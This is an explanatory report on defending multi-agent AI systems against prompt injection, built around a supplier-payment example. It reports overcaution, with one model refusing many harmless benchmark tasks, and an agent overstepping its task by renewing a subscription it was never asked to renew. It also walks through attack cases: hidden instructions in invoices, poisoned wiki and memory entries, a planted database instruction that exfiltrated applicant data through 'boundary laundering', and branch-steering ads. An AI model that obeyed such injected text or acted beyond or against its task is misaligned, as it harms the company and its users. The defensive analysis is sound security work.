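Variation makes rare failures harder to find. If an agent follows a hidden instruction in 5% of runs, ten test runs will miss it about 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, a tester needs 299 independent runs. The tester also needs to vary the wording, layout and content of the invoices, because repeating one invoice tests only that invoice.

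The tests should examine tool calls and their important arguments, not the agent's closing message. In Yagubyan's study, the final texts matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even though the agents usually called the same tools. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many runs a comparison needs. A company that tries two defences only once each could choose the worse one by chance.

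Rabanser and colleagues note that compliance audits are harder when an agent's sequence of actions varies. If an auditor compares every payment with a standard list of steps, and 18% of runs depart from it, a company with 1,000 invoices a month will have about 180 departures to review each month. Most may be harmless. Checking whether the account matched the bank's records before the money left would produce fewer false alarms than checking the order of the steps.

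An investigator who wants to know why the agent paid a thief can't rely on running the task again. The wiki, the memory store and the model may all have changed since then. Even with the original context, the agent may take a different path, and ten correct payments in a row would not rule out that context as the cause of the first decision. The company needs a record of the model's outputs and the tool results from the original run, so that an investigator can replay it without running the model again.

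Deterministic serving would let the investigator regenerate the decision as well, but only if the company had used it for the original payment. A deterministic copy set up afterwards rounds numbers differently from the original, faster server and may choose another token. Zhao and colleagues guarantee a match only if the model weights, settings, hardware and software stay the same, so an upgrade can also break it.

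When the conditions match, the investigator can remove a suspect memory and see in one run whether the payment stops. If the decision was nearly tied, removing any sentence might have changed it, so the investigator should also try removing a few harmless sentences instead and check that the payment still goes through.

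## What do existing network, endpoint and access controls still stop?

Most companies that deploy agents already have firewalls, endpoint detection, data-loss prevention, access management and security logging. Engineers built these tools around people and around programs that follow fixed steps, but the tools still stop some attacks on agents.

### Firewalls and egress rules

A firewall with strict egress rules blocks outgoing connections to any destination that isn't on an approved list, whatever made the agent try to connect. If a hidden instruction tells a coding assistant to download a program from an attacker's server, the download fails because the server isn't on the list. The firewall allows the download if the attacker has put the program on a popular code-sharing site that is on the list because the company's developers need it.

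In voluntary practices issued in October 2026, three US agencies recommend strict lists of this kind, with traffic routed through a monitored gateway, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. OpenAI warns that an agent that can run commands and connect to any address can get around higher-level controls, such as limits on its other tools.

Egress rules don't help when the attacker can receive data at an approved destination. The mail agent has to write to suppliers and the records agent has to open their websites, and the attacker may be one of those suppliers. In EchoLeak, the stolen data left through an approved Microsoft address. Egress rules also don't stop a payment to a thief, because the payment request goes to the company's own bank.

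The company can still use the firewall to separate its agents. If only the payment agent's server can connect to the bank interface, a manipulated mail agent can't connect to it directly and has to get the payment agent to send the request.

### Endpoint detection

Endpoint detection software on laptops and servers records which programs start, which files they change and which connections they open, and it can stop a program whose behaviour resembles an attack. This works once an attack on an agent turns into ordinary malware. If the coding assistant runs the attacker's program, the software can treat that program like any other suspicious one. It could also have flagged the installation script in MemoryTrap if someone had listed the agent's memory files as sensitive.

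The software has little to detect when the mail agent forwards a false account number, because the harness is an approved program sending a normal message and there is no malicious file. Coding agents, by contrast, start programs, install packages and rewrite files all day, so an alarm for unusual behaviour will either go off constantly or have to ignore much of what an attacker would do.

A company's ability to monitor an agent also depends on where the agent runs. A company usually can't install its own software on a provider's servers, so it depends on the provider's records. If the agent runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's account, the company's software may attribute the agent's actions to the employee. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends a hardened harness for such agents and suggests a tightly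 controlled container, which limits what the agent can access on the machine.

### Data-loss prevention

Data-loss prevention software searches outgoing emails and uploads for sensitive content, such as card numbers or files labelled "confidential". It can stop the mail agent from attaching a competitor's price list to a reply, if somebody has labelled the list.

An agent can easily get past such a check without trying, because its job includes rewriting text. A summary of the price list doesn't carry the file's label, and a single price in a web address looks like any other number. A stricter filter that blocked all prices would stop the mail agent from discussing an invoice with the supplier who sent it. The filter would have to check whether the recipient may receive the information, so that Harrow Paper could receive Harrow's prices but no other company's. Even then, it would not stop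 a fraudulent payment, because the payment contains nothing secret.

### Identity and access management

Identity and access management determines who can log in and what each account can do. It is probably the most useful of the five controls for the example company, because no email can make an agent use a permission that the agent doesn't have. If the mail agent has no access to the bank, an attacker has to go through another agent.

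This control can't distinguish a good request from a bad one if the agent has permission to make both. Sotiropoulos notes that in EchoLeak, Copilot leaked data using the victim's permissions. He concludes that zero trust, the practice of checking every request instead of trusting whatever is inside the company's network, still matters but is not enough alone.

Many companies also give agents more access than they need. NIST describes people handing agents their own passwords, and developers giving agents long-lived API keys. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, because the key doesn't prove who is presenting it. NIST adds that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

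### Security logging

A logging system collects records from the other controls and searches them for suspicious combinations. It doesn't block anything, but it can help people block an attack sooner. A rule that counts payments would catch twenty transfers of $4,900 in a morning but miss a single payment of $4,800 to a false Harrow account, which differs from last month's payment only in the account number.

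| Control | What it checks | Attack it can stop | Attack it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress rules | Where a connection goes | Upload to an unlisted server | Theft through an email to a supplier |
| Endpoint detection | Programs, files and connections on a machine | Malware that an agent downloads and runs | A false account number in a normal message |
| Data-loss prevention | Content leaving the company | A labelled file sent outside | A summary of the same file |
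| Access management | Whether an account has permission | A payment by the mail agent | A wrong payment by the payment agent |
| Security logging | Records of past events | A long series of payments, after the first few | A single payment that looks routine |

### A payment that every control allows

In each of the attacks in the last column, an approved program uses a valid credential to reach an approved destination, but for the wrong purpose. OpenAI's example of an invoice agent that renews a document-signing subscription shows that this can happen without an attacker. The signing service is an approved vendor, the harness is an approved program, the credential is valid, the payment contains no secrets, and the log records an ordinary transaction.

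None of the five checks tests whether an action falls within the agent's assigned task. The company asked the agent to pay invoices, not to renew contracts. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment. The agent could then still pay routine invoices, but a manager would have to approve the renewal.

### Do familiar security principles still apply?

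Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that most security frameworks assume software with a fixed control flow, clear trust boundaries, no memory between runs and recognisable hostile input, and that none of these assumptions holds for systems with several agents. A reader commenting on NIST's post objects more narrowly that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there.

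OpenAI holds that identity management, zero trust and secure software development remain the basis of agent security, as long as companies apply them to actions and tasks as well as logins. NIST takes a similar view and describes most current problems as decades-old mistakes that agents make worse. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this position, because security chiefs will buy agents more readily if they can protect them with methods they already use. Vendors of new security products for agents have the opposite interest.

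The disagreement arises partly because people have different controls in mind. An agent's variability weakens any control that depends on predicting its behaviour, such as an alarm for unusual activity, but not a check on a single action. A bank interface that rejects payments above $5,000 will reject one of $6,000 however the agent came to request it. OpenAI's position is therefore convincing for actions that a company can define in advance, for example by amount or recipient. The sceptics have a better case when the problem is the purpose of an action, because somebody first has to state that purpose in a form that software can check. OpenAI accepts that no single layer of control can determine whether an action is safe.

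### A separate identity for each agent

If all three agents log in with the clerk's password, the company can't give them different permissions or tell afterwards which of them acted. NIST therefore recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. OpenAI adds that an agent's identity should include its software, the running copy of that software, the task, and often the session.

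The permissions can then follow the task. For one Harrow invoice, the process could go like this:

1. The clerk signs in and asks the mail agent to process invoice 1182.
2. The company's identity service creates a task token, a signed digital pass that names the clerk, the running copy of the mail agent and the purpose.
3. When the mail agent requests the payment, the identity service exchanges this token for a narrower one. It lets the payment agent make one payment to Harrow, of up to $4,800, within the next ten minutes.
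4. A gateway in front of the bank interface checks the token, the recipient and the amount, and sends the payment.
5. The token expires.

This token would not let the agent renew the signing subscription. It would also be less useful to a thief than an API key, which might work for months and for any payment. A thief who copied the token could only pay Harrow, and would have at most ten minutes to do it.

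Most of the technology for controlling agents' access already exists. NIST points to OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting limited access, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs their own cryptographic identities. DPoP, an extension to OAuth, ties a token to a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. This would help in a case Sotiropoulos describes, in which a coding agent's powerful GitHub token leaks to an agent with fewer privileges. An attacker then gets the second agent to use the token to delete a private repository or make it public. If the coding agent's harness alone held the key, the second agent could not use the token.

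### Passing on part of the authority

Each agent that delegates work should pass on no more authority than it has. If A₀ is the set of actions the original task allows and Lᵢ is the set allowed at the i-th handover, then after n handovers the last agent may do only

Aₙ = A₀ ∩ L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ

The symbol ∩ means that only actions in both sets are allowed, so authority can shrink along the chain but never grow. NIST mentions a proposed standard, Transaction Tokens, that would carry this information from one agent to the next. In the ServiceNow attack, the agents had all the administrator's privileges. If A₀ had covered only reading one ticket and setting its category, the record agent could not have copied text from another ticket, whatever request the first agent sent.

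Delegation also has to be convenient. The Decentralized Identity Foundation gives the example of Bob, who can read Alice's file and wants Carol to read it too. If only Alice can grant access and she is away, Bob will probably give Carol his password. Employees who can't easily delegate a task to an agent are similarly tempted to give it their passwords. NIST warns that an agent could also ask for a password through an MCP feature for requesting more information from the user. MCP's documentation advises against using the feature for sensitive information.

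Task tokens have weaknesses too. If the mail agent takes the recipient and amount from a hostile invoice, the attacker has chosen the token's limits, so the identity service should take them from a purchase order or another record that the agents can't edit. A token that allows a payment "to Harrow" also gives no protection if the gateway looks up Harrow's account in the poisoned wiki. A request such as "deal with this morning's post" is hard to turn into narrow permissions. OpenAI advises pausing to request approval whenever a task outgrows its original scope, but NIST warns that people who receive too many such requests start to click "allow" without reading them.

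### What the logs have to contain

A delegation record shows who started a task, which agents handled it and what authority each one passed on, but not whose text influenced them. In the ServiceNow case, the record would begin with the administrator, although the hostile instruction came from an ordinary user's ticket. The log therefore has to include what the agents read as well as what they did. The table applies OpenAI's minimum list to the payment that went to the thief.

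| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who started the task, which agent acted, and the task | The clerk, the payment agent, invoice 1182 |
| Relevant context and policy | The invoice, the wiki page, the recalled note about Harrow, the $5,000 rule |
| Tool action and destination | A payment call to the bank, with the account number |
| Approvals and enforcement decisions | No approval required, gateway allowed the payment |
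| Result and effect | The bank transferred $4,800 |
| Links to other security records | The clerk's login and the server's network connection |

No single system records all of this. According to OpenAI, an access gateway can record the attempted action, endpoint software can record the condition of the machine, and the harness can record the credentials and often the reason for the action. That reason deserves some caution because the model that chose the action also wrote it, so a hidden instruction can influence both.

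OpenAI recommends that companies minimise or redact sensitive content in logs and keep references to it instead. This protects privacy, but a reference to a wiki page is useless to an investigator if the page has since changed. One compromise is to keep exact copies in a separate encrypted store that only investigators can open, and to delete them after a few months.

An agent that can edit its own log could also destroy the evidence, by mistake or because an attacker told it to. A common protection is to link the entries:

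hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the code stored with the previous record, and H is a hash function. If someone changes the third record, its code changes, and so does every later one. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a system that the agents can't reach.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

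Suppose a finance employee notices a strange payment at 10:00 and shuts down the mail agent. The payment agent has already received another request and has a token valid until 10:08, so it pays the thief again at 10:03. OpenAI warns that ending a task might not cancel a token that another service already holds.

If she revokes the payment agent's access to the bank instead, the second payment fails. But the agent keeps running and can still write to the shared memory store with another credential. The bank may also still be processing a transfer it accepted at 9:58. The company therefore needs to be able to do both, and then check with the bank what happened.

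Revocation can also take time to work. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, and don't check with the issuer that the token is still valid. If tokens last an hour, such a service may accept one for up to an hour after the company revokes it. Ten-minute tokens limit the delay to ten minutes, but an agent on a long task then has to renew its token many times.

Neither operation removes the false note about Harrow from the memory store, so an agent that restarts with new credentials may repeat the mistake. The October practices also recommend finding and restricting ways for an agent's activity to persist, such as code that reopens access later.

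OpenAI suggests revoking only as much of an agent's authority as is needed to contain the problem. For example, a company could block payments while its mail agent continues to answer suppliers. OpenAI also recommends limiting automated responses to actions that people have approved beforehand. Before giving agents broad autonomy, companies should run drills, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempt to send out sensitive data.

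### What NIST has done so far

In January 2026, NIST's centre for AI standards, CAISI, asked the public about agent security through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In February it launched a programme to develop technical standards for agents, as SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported.

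In May, CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these concerns hold back adoption, and that basic security principles remain relevant but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. The summary reports the opinions of people and organisations that chose to reply, many with products to sell or rules to influence, and doesn't measure how well any control works.

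In a separate digest of the replies, the Technology Policy Institute (2026) lists the most frequent specific requests, which include agent identities with limited credentials, a deterministic enforcement layer, monitoring with the ability to undo actions, and human oversight that depends on the level of risk. However, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned that overly prescriptive regulation could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving security.

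Another part of NIST, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, is working on agent identity. In its February draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), the center asked how companies should identify agents and how existing standards might need to change. The draft drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In October, Booth et al. (2026) presented the ten resulting principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The principles call for agents with their own accountable identities, minimal and temporary access, and a record of their actions that they can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It still has to demonstrate the principles with commercial products and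 write a practice guide showing companies how to build such a system.

The October incident practices are finished, but they cover a different problem. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, wrote them with two other agencies. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent's action. The unauthorised renewal might qualify if it were serious enough, but a payment that followed a hidden instruction would not. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the practices for leaving victims exposed. A company attacked by someone else's agent doesn't have that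 agent's harness logs and has to rely on its own.

National Law Review calls these practices the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on reducing the risks of AI agents. But in May, agencies from five countries had already released joint guidance on adopting such agents (CISA, 2026). That guidance recommends that organisations include security controls from the start and begin with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

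### How well published frameworks cover agents

A company that doesn't want to wait for NIST can choose among many existing frameworks. Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how well 16 of them cover the threats to multi-agent systems, and submitted the study in response to CAISI's request.

The researchers wrote an 86-chapter technical description of such systems, then used a generative AI model to search it for threats, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI reviewed these, and the researchers organised the risks into 193 main items in nine categories. Finally, they scored each framework on every item, using a three-point scale on which they expected an average of at least 2.

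Average scores across all frameworks were lowest for non-determinism (1.231) and data leakage (1.340). If the scale runs from 1 to 3, as these figures suggest, at most 23% of the scores for non-determinism were above the minimum. Guidance from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind the list of ten agent risks, scored highest overall at 65.3%. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office scored highest for the development and operation of agents. Five threats appeared in none of the frameworks.

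The study also reports that no framework covers a majority of any category, which seems to contradict OWASP's 65.3%. Both results can be true if the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, and a framework that scored the minimum on every item would still get 33%.

The way the researchers built the list probably lowered some scores. They told the model to leave out risks that NIST's existing publications already address, so scoring those publications against the remaining threats would make them look less complete than they are. The list also contains overlapping items, including two about tools that run unseen behind suggestions on a screen, so the same gap can count twice. The study names only one outside reviewer, and its last phase, a literature search for each threat, was still under way.

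A high score also means only that a framework discusses a threat. A company could follow all of OWASP's guidance on agent identity and still find that its bank accepts a token three minutes after the company revoked it.

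## Can fixed rules bind an agent whose reasoning varies?

A language model may choose a different next step each time it reads the same invoice, but if it can only propose tool calls, ordinary code can apply the same rule every time to decide whether to execute them. Jing and colleagues argue that planning and action should be separate enough for the system to check, delay or block an unsafe decision before it takes effect.

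### Checking one tool call

Suppose the payment agent proposes to send $4,800 to the false Harrow account in the wiki. A policy check in front of the bank interface could apply three rules:

- The amount is at most $5,000, or a finance employee has approved this payment.
- The company has paid this supplier at this account before.
- The company has not already paid this invoice.

The payment breaks the second rule, so the check blocks it. The result doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the payment, and the check doesn't have to detect an attack.

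Checks of this kind have held up better than filters when attackers adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a program that rewrites its injections after learning only whether each one succeeded. Five of the defences had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive program got past four of them, and its success rate against the PIGuard classifier rose from 0% to 28%. It did not get past the fifth, Progent, which limits an agent to the tool calls and arguments that the user's request needs. The program made only a few attempts per attack, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

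Progent enforces its policy deterministically, but a language model writes that policy. If the model grants too many or too few permissions, the code enforces the mistake. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that Progent struggled to set the right permissions when an agent had many tools, and that it blocked almost all the useful tools late in long tasks. The three payment rules don't have this weakness, because a person can write them once and test them.

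A check on a single call also doesn't cover what the agent read earlier, so it can't distinguish Harrow's own price from a competitor's in an email to Harrow.

### Withdrawing tools after a risky read

The simplest rule that takes history into account is to withdraw an agent's dangerous tools as soon as the agent reads anything from outside. Dongol (2026) calls this rule a fence in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* and proves what it guarantees, using a program to check each step of the proof.

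The proof compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same rules but never obeys untrusted content. A leak is a pair of possible secrets that an attacker can tell apart by watching what the agent sends. The agent is relatively secure if

Leaks(agent) ⊆ Leaks(reference)

which means that obeying injections discloses nothing that the task itself would not disclose. Take an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar adds no leak, because an ordinary meeting request would have obtained it too. An instruction to include a password reset code does add one.

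Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure if the fence withdraws every tool an injection could call no later than the first untrusted read and never gives them back. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that whether the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker can read the agent's messages but not time them. If a plan reads the email before withdrawing the tool, the injected call can go out in between.

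The restriction severely limits an agent whose job is to answer mail, since it could no longer reply to anything it had read. The proof doesn't measure this loss, and a monitor that blocked every call would also satisfy the theorem. Dongol also considers only leaks, so the theorem doesn't cover attacks that cause harm without disclosing anything, such as making an agent pay a thief.

### Labels that follow the data

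Information-flow control is less drastic because it attaches a label to each piece of data and restricts only the actions that the label rules out. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data from unauthorized recipients, from integrity labels, which keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need reliable input. Microsoft's FIDES tracks both kinds of label for everything in the model's context and checks each tool call against them.

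*APPA* (2026), a similar system, gives a rule for combining labels. If R is the set of parties who may read some data and t is how far the system trusts it, then mixing two pieces of data gives

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

When an agent combines two pieces of information, the result may go only to parties who could read both, and it is only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy piece. For example, the mail agent might read an invoice from Harrow and then a buyer-checked price list from a competitor, Birch Supplies.

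| Text in the context | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow's invoice | The company, Harrow | 0 |
| Birch's price list | The company, Birch | 1 |
| Both together | The company | 0 |

The agent can no longer email either supplier, and it can't make a payment that requires a trust level of 1. This keeps Birch's prices from reaching Harrow, but it also blocks a harmless reply about the invoice. Because every outside document lowers the label of the whole context, an agent that reads mail all day soon loses most of its permissions.

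A company also has to label its tools and data before any of this works, but *APPA* lets it add the labels gradually. When some labels are missing, a check passes only if it would still pass with all of them in place.

### Planning before reading

The blocked reply to Harrow is avoidable if the model that chooses the tool calls never reads the outside text. The harness can then label each value separately instead of labelling the whole context. Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models in 2023, and Google DeepMind's CaMeL turned the idea into a working system. For the Harrow invoice, it would operate like this:

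1. The clerk asks the agent to pay invoice 1182 from Harrow.
2. A privileged model reads only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up Harrow's account and makes the payment.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the invoice in a variable whose contents the privileged model never reads.
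4. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount.
5. The interpreter records that the amount came from the invoice and the account number from the wiki. It checks the company's policies for data from those sources before it calls the bank.

A hidden instruction in the invoice can still fool the quarantined model. But the model can only return a wrong amount, because it cannot add a step to the program.

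Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it for agents using a control-flow plan, a program written in advance that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, given the results that come back. An agent has control-flow integrity if it never leaves a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches, such as "if the invoice is overdue, pay today". Untrusted data can then determine which branch the agent takes, but it can't add a new one.

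According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, banking and travel tasks, and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox that permits email. An injected instruction can still make an agent in such a sandbox send out secrets in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from.

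These guarantees depend on the interpreter. CaMeL's programs use a subset of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features of the language, such as error handling, make it hard to prove where information flows. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a gap that other researchers found. Suppose a program sets "account changed" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email announces new bank details. If the email doesn't announce any, the interpreter still labels the "no" as trusted, even though that value depends on what the email said.

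### A database entry that became an instruction

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether several agents remain safe together if each runs CaMeL. They built a three-agent system with GPT-5.2 as both the privileged and the quarantined model. An orchestrator delegated work to a database agent, which could query a table of job applicants, and to a notification agent, which could send emails and Slack messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address, then asked the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack.

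1. The database agent ran its query and returned the records, including the planted instruction. Its privileged model never read them.
2. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarised the records. Its privileged model didn't read them either.
3. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a sentence telling the notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user. Its privileged model read the planted instruction there and wrote a program with two steps, the Slack message and an email to the attacker.

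The first two agents ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. The failure came at the handover, where text that the orchestrator had treated as untrusted data became part of a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The record of the text's source was lost, much as it is when an agent copies a bank account number from an email into the wiki.

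The researchers had switched off CaMeL's security policies to test control-flow integrity alone. A policy that allowed email only to company addresses would have stopped this theft, but one based on where the data came from might not have, because the notification agent received the records as user input.

Protecting agents individually does stop some attacks. A second test used planted text to try to make a database agent query a private table. All five attempts failed because the attack needed an extra step in that agent's own plan.

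### When individual protection is not enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the applicant database was not an isolated case. The proof covers systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes instructions from one parent and can call its children as tools. It has four conditions:

- The system contains at least two agents.
- At least one tool returns untrusted data.
- For every tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call it and return the result.
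- For any two tools an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call the first and use its result in what it sends to the second. Other agents count as tools here.

Such a system lacks control-flow integrity even if each of its agents has it. If the agent that reads the untrusted data has a child, some request will make it put that data into the child's instructions. The mail agent at the example company is in this position because it reads invoices and instructs the payment agent. If the agent has no child, it has a parent, which can request the data from it and then use the answer in a second request to the same agent.

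Most useful systems meet these conditions. However, the theorem shows only that at least one dangerous instruction exists, not that employees will ever give it or that an attack will then succeed. The last condition also suggests a fix, keeping untrusted results out of another agent's instructions.

### A separate channel for data

The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, does this by dividing every message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and a set of named values, which that model can use in its program without reading them. The mail agent's instruction might be "pay the supplier the amount provided", with "Harrow Paper" and "4,800" as the values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it passes on each value with its provenance.

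To measure the effect, the researchers built MultiAgentDojo by splitting the tools in AgentDojo among two to four sub-agents and adding an orchestrator. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 combinations of a task and an attack. The first three columns of figures show the attack success rate, and the last three show the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| Model | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, CaMeL on each agent | Attacks, multi-CaMeL | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, CaMeL on each agent | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
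|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

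The 0.2% average is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who knows how the company's agents work together. About nine of the 4,745 attempts succeeded, all through boundary laundering. AgentDojo's attacks were written for single agents, so they get through only if the orchestrator happens to copy the hostile text into an instruction and the next agent follows it. In the applicant test, where an attack got past three protected agents, the researchers chose a task that required the orchestrator to pass the data on and gave the next agent an email tool. A real attacker would also look for such a task.

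GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so its results can't show whether CaMeL helps. The researchers also warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed, and zero successes in 949 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. A better reason than these results to trust multi-CaMeL is the argument that untrusted text can't reach a privileged model if the interpreter has no gaps.

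### What the restrictions cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in task completion under multi-CaMeL as modest for the strongest models. That is a fair description of the added drop when moving from CaMeL on each agent to multi-CaMeL, but less so of the total drop. GPT-5.5 completed 66.0% of the tasks instead of 86.6%, a drop of nearly a quarter. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test, so its row understates how well it did. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

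On a second set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate from 87.5% to 79.5% and Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.9%. Completion rates with the extension were an average of 3.2 percentage points lower than with CaMeL on each agent, though GPT-4.1's was 16.1 points lower and two other models' were slightly higher.

Most failures came from writing the plan before seeing any data. The privileged model needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers added it to the tool descriptions. Sometimes the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result, when it was too late to add one. In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar, such as readings for a different period, and the orchestrator's program used them without detecting the error. A plan for paying invoices could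 likewise use last month's invoice by mistake.

The guarantee also covers only agents arranged as a tree. At the example company, the three agents also exchange text through the wiki and the memory store, which are outside multi-CaMeL's two channels. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest applying the same principle there, so that text doesn't become more trusted by moving between agents, but they leave the method to future work.

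### A correct plan with a false account number

Control-flow integrity protects the steps an agent takes, but not the facts it uses in them. Suppose the company has installed multi-CaMeL, and the wiki contains the thief's account number. The agent fetches the invoice, looks up the account and pays the thief, even though every step runs in the right order and nobody has injected an instruction.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack, which it calls branch steering. The paper studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, using plans with many branches for what might appear there. For example, a plan might include closing any cookie notice. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice and so make the agent click on it. The agent then follows an approved branch to the attacker's website.

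Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that such attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one that divided the work between a planner and a quarantined model. Their system, COBRA, reduced the rate to 0% by also fixing in advance which destinations and values each branch may use. It kept 97% of that second agent's performance on ordinary tasks.

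The 89.5% came from a version of CaMeL without the security policies on data that its designers intended. The test also favoured COBRA, which had a result of 0%, because the researchers designed the benchmark alongside the defence and counted an attack as successful only if it broke a constraint that COBRA could enforce. The comparison still shows that a fixed plan alone gives little protection when the attack changes a value.

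One group of 33 tests resembles the Harrow fraud. COBRA accepts a security-critical value only if it comes from the user's request or from a source that the plan authorises; otherwise it asks the user. Both comparison agents failed every one of these tests that they could run. COBRA failed 55% of the 33 when only this safeguard was switched off.

Rules about values also need enough detail to separate a harmful action from a permitted one. In another test, the user asked the agent to comment on an issue at the code-hosting site GitLab, and an injection was designed to make it add an access key to a different project. Both requests went to GitLab, so all 14 attacks of this type succeeded when COBRA restricted only which sites the agent could contact. All 14 failed when COBRA had a list of the site's operations and allowed only the ones in the plan, but few websites publish such a list.

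For supplier payments, the company could keep a register of confirmed accounts that no agent can edit. A new account enters the register only after two employees have each confirmed it with the supplier, and the gateway in front of the bank rejects payments to unregistered accounts. The thief's account isn't in the register, so the payment fails even though the agent followed its plan correctly.

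The second employee helps only if the two work independently. If both call the number in the fraudulent letter, the second call adds almost no protection. The rule also doesn't catch a second payment of the same invoice or a wrong amount, such as US dollars paid for an invoice in Canadian dollars.

### What a person actually approves

The register still relies on human judgment, but only when an account changes. If the company has 1,000 invoices a month and ten suppliers change banks, two employees make 20 checks between them. If an employee had to approve every payment instead, and one in 1,000 were fraudulent, she would review 999 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one. NIST's warning that people start to click "allow" without reading is plausible under these conditions, but it doesn't include a measured rate, so a company can't use it to work out how many requests are too many.

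The scope of an approval also matters. Dongol compares two designs for an agent that answers email. In the first, the user's approval allows the next use of the send tool, whatever the message contains, so an injected instruction can use that approval to send private data, and the reply the user wanted never goes out. In the second, the approval covers only the exact message the user approved, so an injected call succeeds only if it sends that same text.

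Even the second design has a small leak. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected call sends it one step early. An attacker who can time the agent's messages then learns that they match. This would rarely matter in an office, but it shows how much a guarantee depends on what the attacker can observe.

Exact approval also doesn't help an employee who can't judge what she is approving. Sotiropoulos describes a finance operator who approved a fraudulent payment on an assistant's assurance. The case illustrates the risk but doesn't show how often agents mislead people. Dash and colleagues measured attacks that a user's ordinary "yes" sets off, but they tested the agents' behaviour, not people's judgment.

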